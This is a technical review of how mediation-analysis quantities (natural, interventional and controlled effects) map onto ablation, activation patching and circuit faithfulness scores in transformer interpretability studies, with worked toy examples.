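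In a 2017 passage that Miles quotes, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argue that the interventional effect can be nonzero without a natural one only in "extremely unusual settings", because the exposure would have to affect the mediator only in people whose outcome does not depend on the mediator. Miles responds by assuming that this never happens. Under that assumption, NIE^R detects mediation, but it can still have the wrong sign, even when every individual effect has the same sign.

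If the rate in the table is instead 2 in the first pair and −10 in the second, the head raises the score by 2 in the first pair and still does nothing in the second, so the natural indirect effect is 1. The average rate is −4, so NIE^R is −4 × 0.5 = −2, which has the opposite sign. In simulations with a simple model, Yu and colleagues varied one coefficient and found that the two indirect effects had opposite signs over part of its range. On this evidence, the 2017 reply is convincing for an exact zero but not for errors of size or sign, which need only an ordinary covariance.

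Nguyen and colleagues instead defend the interventional effects as a way to answer questions about hypothetical programmes, such as what would happen to students' college readiness if a modified course gave them a different distribution of self-awareness. Some statisticians complain that the effects do not add up to the total effect, and Nguyen and colleagues reply that they were not designed to explain it. Miles likewise accepts NIE^R as a comparison of two policies that assign the mediator at random. For a network, the policy would be to run a head on a randomly chosen prompt. Few people want to do that for its own sake, but the resulting drop in performance measures how much the network's average performance depends on the head's output matching the prompt.

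NIE^R can be wrong even when the head and the input do not interact. Miles proves that without such an interaction, the natural indirect effect, NIE^R and the portion eliminated are all equal on average, but his theorem also assumes that under a given exposure, people's mediator values are unrelated to how their outcomes respond to the mediator. The prompt pairs in the table violate that assumption. Within each pair the rate is the same for both inputs, so noising and denoising agree exactly, yet NIE^R is still wrong. Random draws give the natural effects in a network if the score is the sum of a part that depends on the head in the same way for every prompt and a part that does not depend on the head.

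### The identification problem in medicine

Interventional effects are popular despite these faults because natural effects, in medicine, require untestable assumptions known as "cross-world independence". *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2023) recounts how statisticians turned to random draws because these assumptions were often implausible.

Those assumptions fail when the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as often happens. Statisticians call such a common cause a recanting witness. In the HIV study that Miles discusses, a drug regimen may cause toxicity, which can affect both how faithfully patients take their pills and how well the treatment controls the virus. The natural direct effect then requires imagining a patient who has the toxicity of one regimen for the purpose of controlling the virus, but takes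 pills as though suffering the toxicity of the other. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on toxicity, adherence and outcomes can identify the average result of that combination.

Random draws avoid the problem because the investigator never has to combine facts about the same person under two different exposures. The investigator needs the distribution of the mediator under one exposure and the outcome's response to each mediator value under the other, and these can come from different patients. Recanting witnesses are not an obstacle if they are measured, because the investigator can adjust for them.

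Didelez and colleagues looked for real experiments that would produce a natural effect directly, and found few. One is a placebo trial, where every patient receives a tablet and so has the same expectation of being treated, but only some receive the active ingredient. Comparing the two groups separates the ingredient's chemical effect from the psychological one, unless the ingredient has a noticeable side effect that lets patients guess which tablet they got. Another is a study that sends managers the CVs of men and women with the stated sex changed to male on all of them, which isolates the effect of sex through qualifications. Because such designs are rare, Didelez and colleagues consider standardized effects more relevant in practice.

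Nearly every component upstream of a transformer head is a recanting witness, because it responds to the input and affects the output both through the head and around it. In a medical study, a recanting witness prevents researchers from isolating the effect along one path, because they can't observe the same variable at two values at once. Patching produces this combination directly, since the earlier layers keep their clean values along every path around the head, while the head's output is the one that their corrupted values produced.

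The medical justification for random draws therefore does not apply to networks. A researcher who has matched pairs and wants a natural effect can compute it in fewer runs than resampling takes. Random draws are still useful if no pairs exist, or if the researcher wants the average over unrelated donors.

Ablation results can be misread in the same way as results in medicine. Sarvet and colleagues call this mistake "identity slippage". An investigator wants one quantity, estimates another that requires weaker assumptions, and then interprets the estimate as though it were the first. Their example is the claim that a mediator explains some percentage of the total effect, when the estimate is an interventional effect that does not decompose the total effect. According to Yu and colleagues, all 16 applied studies of interventional effects that Sarvet and colleagues reviewed contain statements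 that blur the difference. In the running model, describing the drop as the head's share of the total effect would give 16/22, or 73%, whereas the natural share is 64%.

### What the donor has in common with the prompt

So far, donors could be any prompts in the data set. For the standard interventional effects, the draw is conditional on background characteristics, so that, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, an elderly person does not receive a mediator value typical of a young one. In a language model, researchers can draw donors only from prompts that share the original prompt's template, for the same reason that they compute a separate mean for each template.

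Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the average effect of patching its activation from a noise prompt into a clean prompt, over a distribution of prompt pairs. The definition allows any degree of matching between the two prompts. With its sign reversed, the average is the resample drop if clean and noise prompts are paired at random, and TIE if all the pairs are matched. Because the formula is the same in both cases, a reader has to check how the researchers built the pairs to know which effect they measured.

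Total ablation places no condition on the donor, so the replacement removes all the information that the component carried about this particular prompt. A condition on the donor leaves some of that information in place and makes the ablation partial. If the condition is strict enough to single out one prompt pair, G(x') can only equal M(x'), and the ablation again measures the natural effects.

Didelez and colleagues' definition of a natural effect requires that, when the exposure is x, giving the mediator a draw from its distribution under x reproduces the ordinary outcome. The running model fails this test with unconditional draws, because clean draws on clean prompts give 22.5 instead of 25. It passes when the draw is conditioned on the identity of the pair.

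It is tempting to conclude that each extra condition brings the result closer to the natural effect, but the covariance formula shows otherwise. With a condition, the gap is the average covariance *within* groups of matching prompts, and this can be larger than the covariance overall. Take four pairs in two templates, with a score that is again proportional to the head's output:

| Template | Score per unit of head output | Head on the corrupted prompt |
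|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

Paired ablation leaves an average score of (2 + 6 + 2 + 6)/4 = 4. Unrestricted draws also give 2 × 2 = 4, but draws from the same template give 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 in A and 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 in B. Matching on the template creates an error because the positive covariance within templates had cancelled the negative covariance between them, and matching removes only the covariance within templates.

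As with grouped means, the condition must have the same value for x and x'. A template meets this requirement, but the activation of an earlier head usually does not. Yu and colleagues discuss a version of the interventional effects that matches on such an intermediate variable. Its indirect effect covers only the influence that reaches the mediator without passing through that variable, so it is a different effect rather than a more accurate version of the same one.

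Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which features of the input a component represents. It replaces the component's value with its value on a random donor input that shares those features. If the rest of the network uses nothing else from the component, the network's performance should stay about the same. For a hypothesis about several connected components, the procedure repeats upstream, so different parts of one run can come from different donors. A component that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can receive its value from any input.

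The donors here come from the same data set as the prompts under test, so a scrubbing score is the same kind of quantity as the 2.5 in the running model, not an indirect effect. It measures how much of the link between component and prompt the hypothesis leaves unexplained. If the hypothesis is that the head carries no relevant information, any clean prompt can be the donor and the score falls by 2.5, which is evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis instead includes a feature that differs between the two clean prompts, each prompt can only be its own donor. The score then cannot fall, so the hypothesis passes a test it could not have failed. A pass is informative only if many different prompts share the features in the hypothesis.

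### Random draws in training

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use an interventional effect to train a network and not just to analyse one, and they say they are the first to do so. They start with a frozen network that flies a simulated aircraft, drives a car or identifies birds. An encoder turns its last hidden layer into one vector for each human concept, such as "climb" or "has yellow belly". A new output layer computes the answer from these vectors alone, so the concepts mediate the input's entire effect on the answer.

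One term in the training objective applies to concepts absent from an input. A separate generative model draws a vector for such a concept as if it were present, the system replaces the real vector with this one, and the term penalizes the squared change in the output. Another term encourages the concepts' contributions to add up without interactions.

Rountree and colleagues call the change in the output a per-sample analogue of the interventional indirect effect. The change is the difference between an intact run and a run with a draw, which is the hybrid form. The hybrid's extra part should be negligible here, because the draw is conditional on the input itself. A draw for the concept's actual label would reproduce the vector that the encoder computes. The draw for the opposite label is the weak point. No training example combines an input without a yellow belly with the label "has yellow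 belly", so the generative model has to extrapolate from other birds.

The objective squares each change, so positive and negative changes cannot cancel. This makes it stricter than requiring the average effect to be zero, because the penalty reaches zero only if practically every draw leaves the output unchanged. A network with zero penalty would avoid the false positives in Miles's objection, at least for the concepts and draws that appear in training.

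### Sampling noise

A paired ablation gives one score per pair, but a resampled score also depends on which donors the researcher draws. In the running model, a researcher who draws one random donor for each of the two clean prompts gets an average ablated score of 3, 7, 11 or 15 with equal probability. The reported drop is then 22, 18, 14 or 10. The expected drop is 16, which no single draw produces, and the standard deviation is 4.5.

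Running every prompt with every donor removes this noise, but for 1,000 pairs it takes a million ablated runs per component, against 1,000 for paired ablation. Kramár and colleagues already consider averaging over pairs a serious computational burden, because a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. If prompts are plentiful, using one donor per prompt and as many prompts as possible gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs, because adding prompts reduces both sources of noise, while adding donors reduces only one.

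The way a researcher assigns donors also affects the noise. Using one donor for all prompts raises the standard deviation in the running model from 4.5 to 6, because an unusual donor shifts every score in the same direction. For the interventional direct effect, writing the same draw into both prompts of a pair cancels part of the noise in the subtraction. This lowers the standard deviation from 4.7 with separate draws to 3.2.

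Some programs exclude a prompt's own partner from its possible donors. With only two pairs, this leaves the scores 10 and 4, which average 7 instead of 9. With the same covariance, this shift of 2 would fall to about 0.2 for ten pairs and 0.002 for a thousand, so it matters mainly when a strict condition leaves few donors in each group.

Averaging absolute changes keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it causes a larger distortion. Kramár and colleagues define a contribution as the absolute value of the average effect, but their fast approximation averages the absolute values of the individual effects. Under random draws, this can make a component look important only because its effects vary from draw to draw. In the running example with clean donors, the four possible changes in the score are 0, +10, −20 and 0. They average −2.5, but their absolute values average 7.5.

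## What published studies of single components report

Studies of single components usually give each attention head, neuron or layer one score and rank them by it. Several take the score's name from mediation analysis. Listing the runs behind each score shows whether the name fits, what the researchers divided the difference between them by, and which prompts they averaged over.

### Gender bias on a ratio scale

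The oldest study covered here is *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues describe as a first attempt to use mediation analysis to interpret language models. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and defined the score Y as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example, replacing "nurse" with "man" raised Y from 0.14 (3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she") to 13.1 (31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she").

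Let x be the edited prompt and x' the original. The three effects are

TE = E[Y(x)/Y(x') − 1],

NDE = E[Y(x, M(x'))/Y(x') − 1],

NIE = E[Y(x', M(x))/Y(x') − 1].

In the example TE is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The runs are the ones in Pearl's definitions, so the "natural indirect effect" here is PIE. But each difference is divided by Y(x') before averaging, which gives more weight to pairs with a low score on the original prompt. The running model shows how much this can matter:

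| Effect | Pair 1, divided by Y(x') | Pair 2, divided by Y(x') | Mean ratio | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDE | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| PIE | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Interaction | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| TE | 9 | 7 | 8 | 22 |

The direct effect is nearly twice the pure indirect effect on the difference scale, but the indirect effect is larger on the ratio scale.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from Winobias, a data set about which person a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the score compares the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The edit changes "she" to "he". The component M is the set of attention weights from the last word, not the head's output, so an indirect effect reflects only the influence of where the head attends.

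For their main results, Vig and colleagues also filtered out examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The filter kept a different set of 61 to 101 examples for each model, so comparing two models also means comparing two sets of prompts. The broad trend towards larger effects in larger models also appears without the filter.

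Within the filtered set, a few heads accounted for most of the indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads selected by a greedy search were in layers 4 and 5.

### When direct and indirect effects add up

Vig and colleagues also report that the total effect is approximately NDE + NIE, which they call surprising for a nonlinear model. They show in an appendix that, with PIE as the indirect effect, the sum is exact only if there is no interaction. To test for interaction, they compared TIE with PIE for every head on every Winobias example. A line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two indirect effects agree well on average, but individual examples can have sizeable interactions.

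Small effects on a ratio scale also tend to add up for a reason that has little to do with the network. Suppose the input's direct and indirect influences add in the logarithm of the score. They then multiply in the score itself:

1 + TE = (1 + NDE)(1 + PIE),

so the sum misses the total effect by NDE × PIE. If NDE is 0.1 and PIE is 0.135, the total is about 0.249, the Winobias average for GPT-2 small, and the missing product is only about 0.014. On the profession prompts, the same model's average total effect is 112. An even split of that effect would make NDE and PIE about 9.6 each, and their sum would be only 19. The approximate sum that Vig and colleagues found for heads on Winobias is thus no guide to prompts with large effects.

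They did not face this problem for neurons, because they tested the sum only with all neurons as the component. That component carries the whole effect by definition, so NDE is zero. For the same neurons taken one at a time, they added up the indirect effects and found much smaller numbers:

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 |
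| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

They conclude that neurons combine synergistically. For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%, from which they conclude that heads work mostly independently.

The ratio scale could produce much of this contrast. If each of 100 neurons multiplies the score by 1.05 whatever the others do, their single effects of 0.05 add up to 5, but together they multiply the score by 131.5, an effect of 130.5. These numbers resemble the first row of the table, even though the neurons' effects on the log of the score are additive. Head effects are too small for the scale to distort them this much. The sum over neurons also counts some influence repeatedly, since a neuron in one layer affects neurons in the next. Recomputing both columns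 with logarithms would show how much synergy remains.

### Restoring a component after noise

In 2022 Meng and colleagues applied mediation analysis to factual recall, with a method known as causal tracing. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, describe its three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is". The corrupted run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, here "Italy". In the third run, the subject is still noisy but one component has its clean value. The "indirect effect" is

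Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x'),

where Y is the probability of the expected answer. This is PIE. The name "indirect effect" is correct but leaves the direction unstated, and the same noise could equally well be used to measure TIE. The list of ablation methods by McGrath and colleagues includes "noise ablation", which gives a component the value it has on a noisy input. Applied to a clean run, it yields Y(x, M(x')) and hence TIE. They credit causal tracing with extensive use of noise ablation, but a causal-tracing score comes from restoring the clean value.

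Causal tracing adds random noise to input embeddings, so the estimand is PIE averaged over both noise and prompts. A noisy embedding usually corresponds to no actual word, so ordinary text would not produce the baseline run, although the restored value M(x) does come from a run on ordinary text.

Modica and colleagues used the method on SpiritLM, a model that extends Llama 2 to handle both text and speech. They started from almost 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, made spoken versions with a speech synthesizer, and kept the prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly. They aligned the audio with the text to find the speech tokens that correspond to the subject. They report averages over 754 prompts.

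With text input, SpiritLM showed strong effects around the subject tokens, especially in the middle MLP layers, and at the last token in the upper layers. This pattern was nearly identical to that of the text-only model it extends. With speech input, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, although some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues infer that the text mechanism carries over only partly to speech.

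PIE is not divided by the total effect, so a component can have a weaker PIE without mediating a smaller share of the effect. Suppose noise lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 with text and from 0.3 to 0.1 with speech, and restoring an MLP recovers half the loss in both cases. The indirect effects are then 0.3 for text and 0.1 for speech. The number of tokens may also matter, because if a subject occupies more tokens in speech than in text, restoring the component at one token brings back less of the subject in speech. Dividing by the total effect and restoring all of the subject's tokens together would make the comparison fairer.

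The scale of the score is also uncertain, because the formula uses probabilities but the description of the experiment uses log probabilities. A rise from 1% to 2% is an effect of 0.01 in probability and 0.69 in log probability. Modica and colleagues say their evidence cannot show whether the difference comes from a real failure of transfer, noise in the experiment, or problems in matching speech to text.

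### A natural indirect effect with a changed answer

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses patching in the other direction. Its prompts are puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the next word should be "Ottawa", the capital of Oshawa's country, which the prompt never names. The experiments test whether Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, first identifies the country and then its capital.

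The researchers took a head's output at the last token of an alternative prompt and put it into the run on the normal prompt. They compared this patched run with the intact one, so the difference is

Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')),

which is TIE. The paper calls it the natural indirect effect, correct in the later sense of the term but not in Pearl's. Vig and colleagues use the same name for an effect measured in the opposite direction.

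The corrupted prompt changes the country, the type of question and all the examples, but the score responds mainly to the country. For example, the normal prompt might ask for the capital of the country that contains Chicago, and the corrupted prompt for the telephone code of the country where the University of Tokyo is located. The correct answers are Washington and 81, but the researchers compare the logits of Washington and Tokyo, the capital of the corrupted prompt's country. A head that transmits only the country should shift the answer towards Tokyo. A head that transmits only the request for a telephone code may make both capitals less likely, but there is no particular reason to expect it to favour one over the other.

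The reported "logit-difference variation" divides the average TIE by the average intact score Y(x), not by the total effect. If both prompts ask for capitals and the data include both orders equally often, the total effect is twice the intact score, as it is for swapped names in indirect object identification. A head that transmitted the whole effect would then score 200%. If the prompts ask different types of question, the total effect may not be twice the intact score, because neither capital is a correct answer to the alternative prompt. The percentage can still rank heads on one task, but it is not the share of the total effect that a head transmits.

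One pair of heads in layer 24 had the strongest influence. Patching it from university-and-telephone-code prompts into city-and-capital prompts raised the alternative country's capital to first place more than 40% of the time and into the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without patching, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. These ranks are good evidence that the heads carry information about the country that transfers from one type of question to another. A lower logit difference alone would be weaker evidence, because it could result just from the normal answer becoming less likely.

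The paper also finds that multiplying the patched output by a constant, such as 1.5 to 4, tends to improve the results. This sets the component to a scaled-up version of M(x') that may not occur on any prompt, so the estimand is no longer a natural effect. A stronger response to the scaled output shows that the network can use the output's direction, but it doesn't measure how much of the original effect passes through the heads.

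### Total effects without a second prompt

Other studies use no corrupted prompt, and their scores measure the effect of changing the component. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues set induction heads to zero and compared Y(x) with Y(x, 0). The "total effect" of McGrath and colleagues measures the same kind of effect, but uses resample ablation.

"The Hydra Effect" used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. The score was the logit of the intact model's most likely token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For each prompt, the study replaced a layer's output with its values on 15 other prompts from the same data set and averaged the results. Those prompts are also factual, so this measures the effect of breaking the link between a layer's output and its own prompt.

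McGrath and colleagues compared this with each layer's direct effect on the logits. They had expected the ablation effect to be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. A toy example from their paper shows how this can happen. Let

y = u + f,

where u is a component's output and f is the response of a later one. If f is 0 while the first component works and u after someone sets it to zero, then y is u in both runs. The ablation has no effect on the output, although the first component supplies all of it in the intact run. A later component that always subtracts u would also make the ablation effect zero, because it erases the first component's contribution whether or not anyone ablates it.

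Both patterns appeared in Chinchilla. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt increased layer 20's contribution to the answer. Late MLPs normally reduced the top answer's logit, but they reduced it less after ablation of an attention layer that promoted that answer. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in the later response, nearly all of it in the MLPs. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, not its size. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the top answer's logit would lower the logit by about 0.6.

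Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. This shows that dropout isn't necessary for such behaviour. Dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2, although McGrath and colleagues say their finding disproves the hypothesis.

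### Three effects of a successor head

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, separate the effects of a single head in more detail. A successor head turns a token such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", or "1" into "2". They studied head 0 of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text, and used the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. They compare the loss before and after one of three changes:

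- For the direct effect, leave the run intact until the end, then subtract the head's output from the residual stream and add the ablated output.
- For the indirect effect, ablate the head from the start, then subtract the ablated output at the end and restore the original. Only the later components have changed their contributions.
- For the total effect, ablate the head and leave the change in place throughout.

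These definitions come from their appendix. The main text describes a "direct effect mean ablation" in which they patch in the mean output and restore the original at the end of the network. By the appendix's definitions, that procedure measures the indirect effect. The results suggest that the mistake is in the description. On prompts where the head lowers the loss, the main text attributes 38.2% of the reduction to succession, which is close to the appendix's direct effect under resample ablation and far from either indirect effect:

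| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

The small gap between mean and resample ablation makes sense for the direct effect, because only the final normalization and the softmax come after the replacement. The score is therefore likely to be closer to a linear function of the replaced value than it would be if the change passed through several layers.

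Gould and colleagues argue that the direct effect is the largest of the three. The percentages do not establish this, because each is a share of a different total. If a head reduced the loss by 10 units directly and 100 indirectly, a third of the direct reduction would be 3.3 units, while 6.5% of the indirect reduction would be 6.5 units. The total effect offers some support for the claim. If it were a weighted average of the direct and indirect effects, the shares in the table would give the direct effect a weight of about 65% under mean ablation and 89% under resample ablation. This check is rough, because losses do not add up exactly and each total includes only the prompts on which that ablation raised the loss.

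Another test in "Successor Heads" used 64 prompts that continue a numbered list. On every prompt, the successor head had a larger direct effect on the correct answer than any other head. The paper presents this as evidence that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists. The result is strong evidence that the head contributes to the answer, but testing necessity requires measuring the total effect, because later layers might compensate if the head were missing. It also requires checking whether the ablated model still gives the right answer.

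### One reference value in both conversations

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, comes closest to the controlled direct effect in its textbook form. The study asks whether a model's answer to one question changes its answer to the next. For example, the model answers "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The researcher writes the first answer into the conversation, once as Yes and once as No, and measures the log-odds of Yes for the second question. The difference,

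κ = Y(x) − Y(x'),

is called the coupling. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so κ is the total effect of that token. The data contain 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and the models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The component is a direction in the residual stream, not a head. It is the average difference between the model's internal states after a Yes and after a No. In a band of layers, Armstrong replaces the value along this direction with its mean over 100 passages of Wikipedia text, at every position and in both conversations. The remaining coupling is

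Y(x, m) − Y(x', m) = CDE(m),

where m stands for the reference values at all the layers in the band. The paper does not use the term, but the runs match the definition.

In the 19 instruction-tuned models, ablating the shared direction left between −0.03 and 0.15 of the coupling, so the portion eliminated was between 85% and 103% of the total effect. Ablating a random direction left between 0.75 and 1.06. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction, although a random direction removed up to a quarter of the coupling in some models.

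The share is a regression slope, which equals the average of CDE(m)/κ over question pairs, weighted by κ². Positive and negative couplings therefore don't cancel, as they could in a ratio of averages, but the strongest pairs get most of the influence. For example, if one pair has a coupling of 4 that falls to 0 and another has a coupling of 1 that doesn't change, the slope is 1/17, or about 0.06, while the ratio of averages is 0.2.

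A low controlled direct effect also does not show that the rest of the network still works. In Gemma-2-27B, ablating the direction at every position raised perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1,440%. Ablating it at every position except the first token raised perplexity by 10%. This second ablation left at most 14% of the coupling in any instruction-tuned model, much the same as the first, so measuring the coupling alone would not have revealed the damage. In 16 of the 19 models, the second ablation also preserved the answers to at least 90% of questions asked on their own.

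The same paper also uses "share" for a different effect. To find the layer at which information about the first answer moves to later tokens, Armstrong adds the Yes-minus-No difference to the No conversation at the answer's token, one layer at a time, and divides the resulting change by the coupling. This ratio estimates PIE/TE for the whole state at that token, rather than CDE(m)/TE for one direction. It can exceed 1, so it is not a fraction of a whole. In Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached 1.35 in the middle layers, which means the total direct effect was about −0.35 of the coupling.

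### The scores side by side

In this table, G is a draw from another prompt in the same data set. The last column gives one main result for each score.

| Study | Runs and formula | Authors' name | Estimand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | [Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')] / Y(x') | Natural indirect effect | PIE as a ratio | Ten heads match the effect of all 144 in GPT-2 small |
| Modica and colleagues, after Meng and colleagues | Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x'), with noise in x' | Indirect effect | PIE from a random baseline | Strong for text, weak for speech |
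| *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* | [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))] / Y(x) | Natural indirect effect | TIE divided by the clean score | Patching two heads puts the other country's capital first over 40% of the time |
| McGrath and colleagues | Y(x, G) − Y(x) | Total effect | Resample drop with the sign reversed | Later layers restore about 70% of the loss in the middle layers |
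| Gould and colleagues | Loss with the head's output replaced only at the end, minus intact loss | Direct effect | Effect of the head with later components held fixed | Succession accounts for 33% to 38% of the loss reduction |
| Armstrong | [Y(x, m) − Y(x', m)] / [Y(x) − Y(x')] | Share of the coupling remaining | CDE(m)/TE | −0.03 to 0.15 in instruction-tuned models |

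## What circuit faithfulness scores report

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism behind some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which gives a faithfulness score. The runs are of the same kind as in a study of one head, except that the replaced part, M, is everything outside the circuit, while the score is meant to describe the circuit itself.

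### Faithfulness as a direct effect

Suppose every excluded component takes its value from the paired corrupted prompt. The run then gives Y(x, M(x')), as it does when a researcher noises one head. A widely used formula compares this score with the scores of the intact network and of the "empty circuit", a network with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (intact − empty).

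If the researcher writes the corrupted value into every component, the network reproduces its corrupted run, so the empty circuit scores Y(x'). Substituting gives

faithfulness = [Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x')] / [Y(x) − Y(x')] = NDE / TE.

Because M keeps its corrupted value, the change of input can affect the output only along paths that avoid M, which lie inside the circuit. "Direct" therefore means "through the circuit" here, even if the circuit contains dozens of heads in many layers. The shortfall, 1 − NDE/TE, is TIE/TE for all the excluded components together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues likewise identify the unnormalized gap between network and circuit as the noising effect of patching everything outside the circuit. If the excluded components suppress the behaviour on balance, their TIE is negative and the score exceeds 100%.

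Some circuits are sets of edges, which are connections between components. A component can then send its clean value along edges in the circuit and its corrupted value along edges outside it. The score measures a path-specific effect, which is the effect of the input along a chosen set of paths, in this case those made up entirely of circuit edges. With paired values, the score is still a share of the total effect.

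A researcher can also run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values, which gives the circuit's PIE. In the running model, restoring B gives the same run as corrupting M, because neither part feeds the other. In a real network, the two runs differ. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that restoring the circuit lets clean information flow along edges outside it. Excluded components upstream also contribute to the restored values, so a circuit can pass this test even if it depends on those components.

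### One circuit with four scores

In the running model, Y = B(1 + M²), let B be the circuit and the head M the excluded part. The intact score averages 25. The other scores depend on the ablation:

| Ablation | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit / intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Corrupted mean | 6 | 2 | 17% | 24% |
| Resampling from corrupted prompts | 9 | 3 | 27% | 36% |
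| Paired corrupted prompt | 11 | 3 | 36% | 44% |

The circuit is the same in every row, but only the last row gives the natural direct effect as a share of the total effect (NDE/TE), which is 8/22. Resampling gives 6/22, which is the interventional direct effect as a share of the ordinary total effect.

When ablation replaces activations with constants, the empty circuit need not match the model's behavior on any input. Zero ablation sets B and M to 0, so the empty circuit scores 0, although the lowest score on any of the four prompts is 1. The faithfulness of 12% is therefore not CDE(0)/TE, which is 2/22, or 9%. Getting 9% requires subtracting 1, the circuit's average score on the corrupted prompts with M at zero, instead of the empty circuit's 0.

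For the corrupted mean, the numerator happens to equal CDE(1), because B is 1 on both corrupted prompts and so its mean equals its actual value. But the denominator is 25 − 2 = 23 instead of the total effect of 22, because 2 is the score of an artificial network, not the average corrupted score.

Resampling has a similar problem if each component's activation comes from a different donor, because the empty circuit is then a mixture that no single prompt produces. If all components share one donor, the empty circuit reproduces the donor's run, and its average score is the model's average over the corrupted prompts.

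The last column omits the baseline, as some studies do. Omitting it raises the score under every ablation except zero. A circuit that carried no information would still get 3/25, or 12%, under paired patching.

### What the main evaluations compare

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its mean over three-name prompts, computed separately for each template and position. They left each circuit head intact only at the positions where it has a role in their hypothesis, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference.

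"Interpretability in the Wild" does not subtract an empty-circuit score, but this makes little difference, because scores on the corrupted prompts, which use three unrelated names, should average about zero. The 87% is therefore approximately CDE(m)/TE, where m stands for the template means of the excluded heads. The paper also does not ablate the MLPs when computing this score, so the effect "through the circuit" includes anything that passes through them. The MLPs matter, because the network could not do the task when every MLP beyond the first layer was knocked out.

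An incomplete circuit can also get a good score of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes a subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full network and compares the two again. In effect, this measures the influence of the excluded heads again with K removed. The differences were small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads, but a greedy search for the worst subset found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the intact score.

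Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. According to Miller and colleagues, ACDC works backwards from the output and ablates each edge in turn, at all token positions, with values from corrupted prompts. Its usual score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions, here the outputs of the intact and ablated networks. TIE for the excluded edges is defined on the same runs, but it is a difference, while the KL score is a distance. The KL score has no sign and no baseline, so it can't be converted into a share of the total effect, but errors in opposite directions on different prompts can't cancel.

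The normalized formula comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). Their nodes are features learned by sparse autoencoders, plus error terms for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They set excluded nodes to their means over the task's data, so the score belongs with the second row of the table above. It measures the effect of giving the circuit's nodes their clean values while all other nodes stay at their means, relative to a network in which every node is at its mean. They found that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on subject–verb agreement. But they measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, so the earlier layers ran normally for every circuit they tested.

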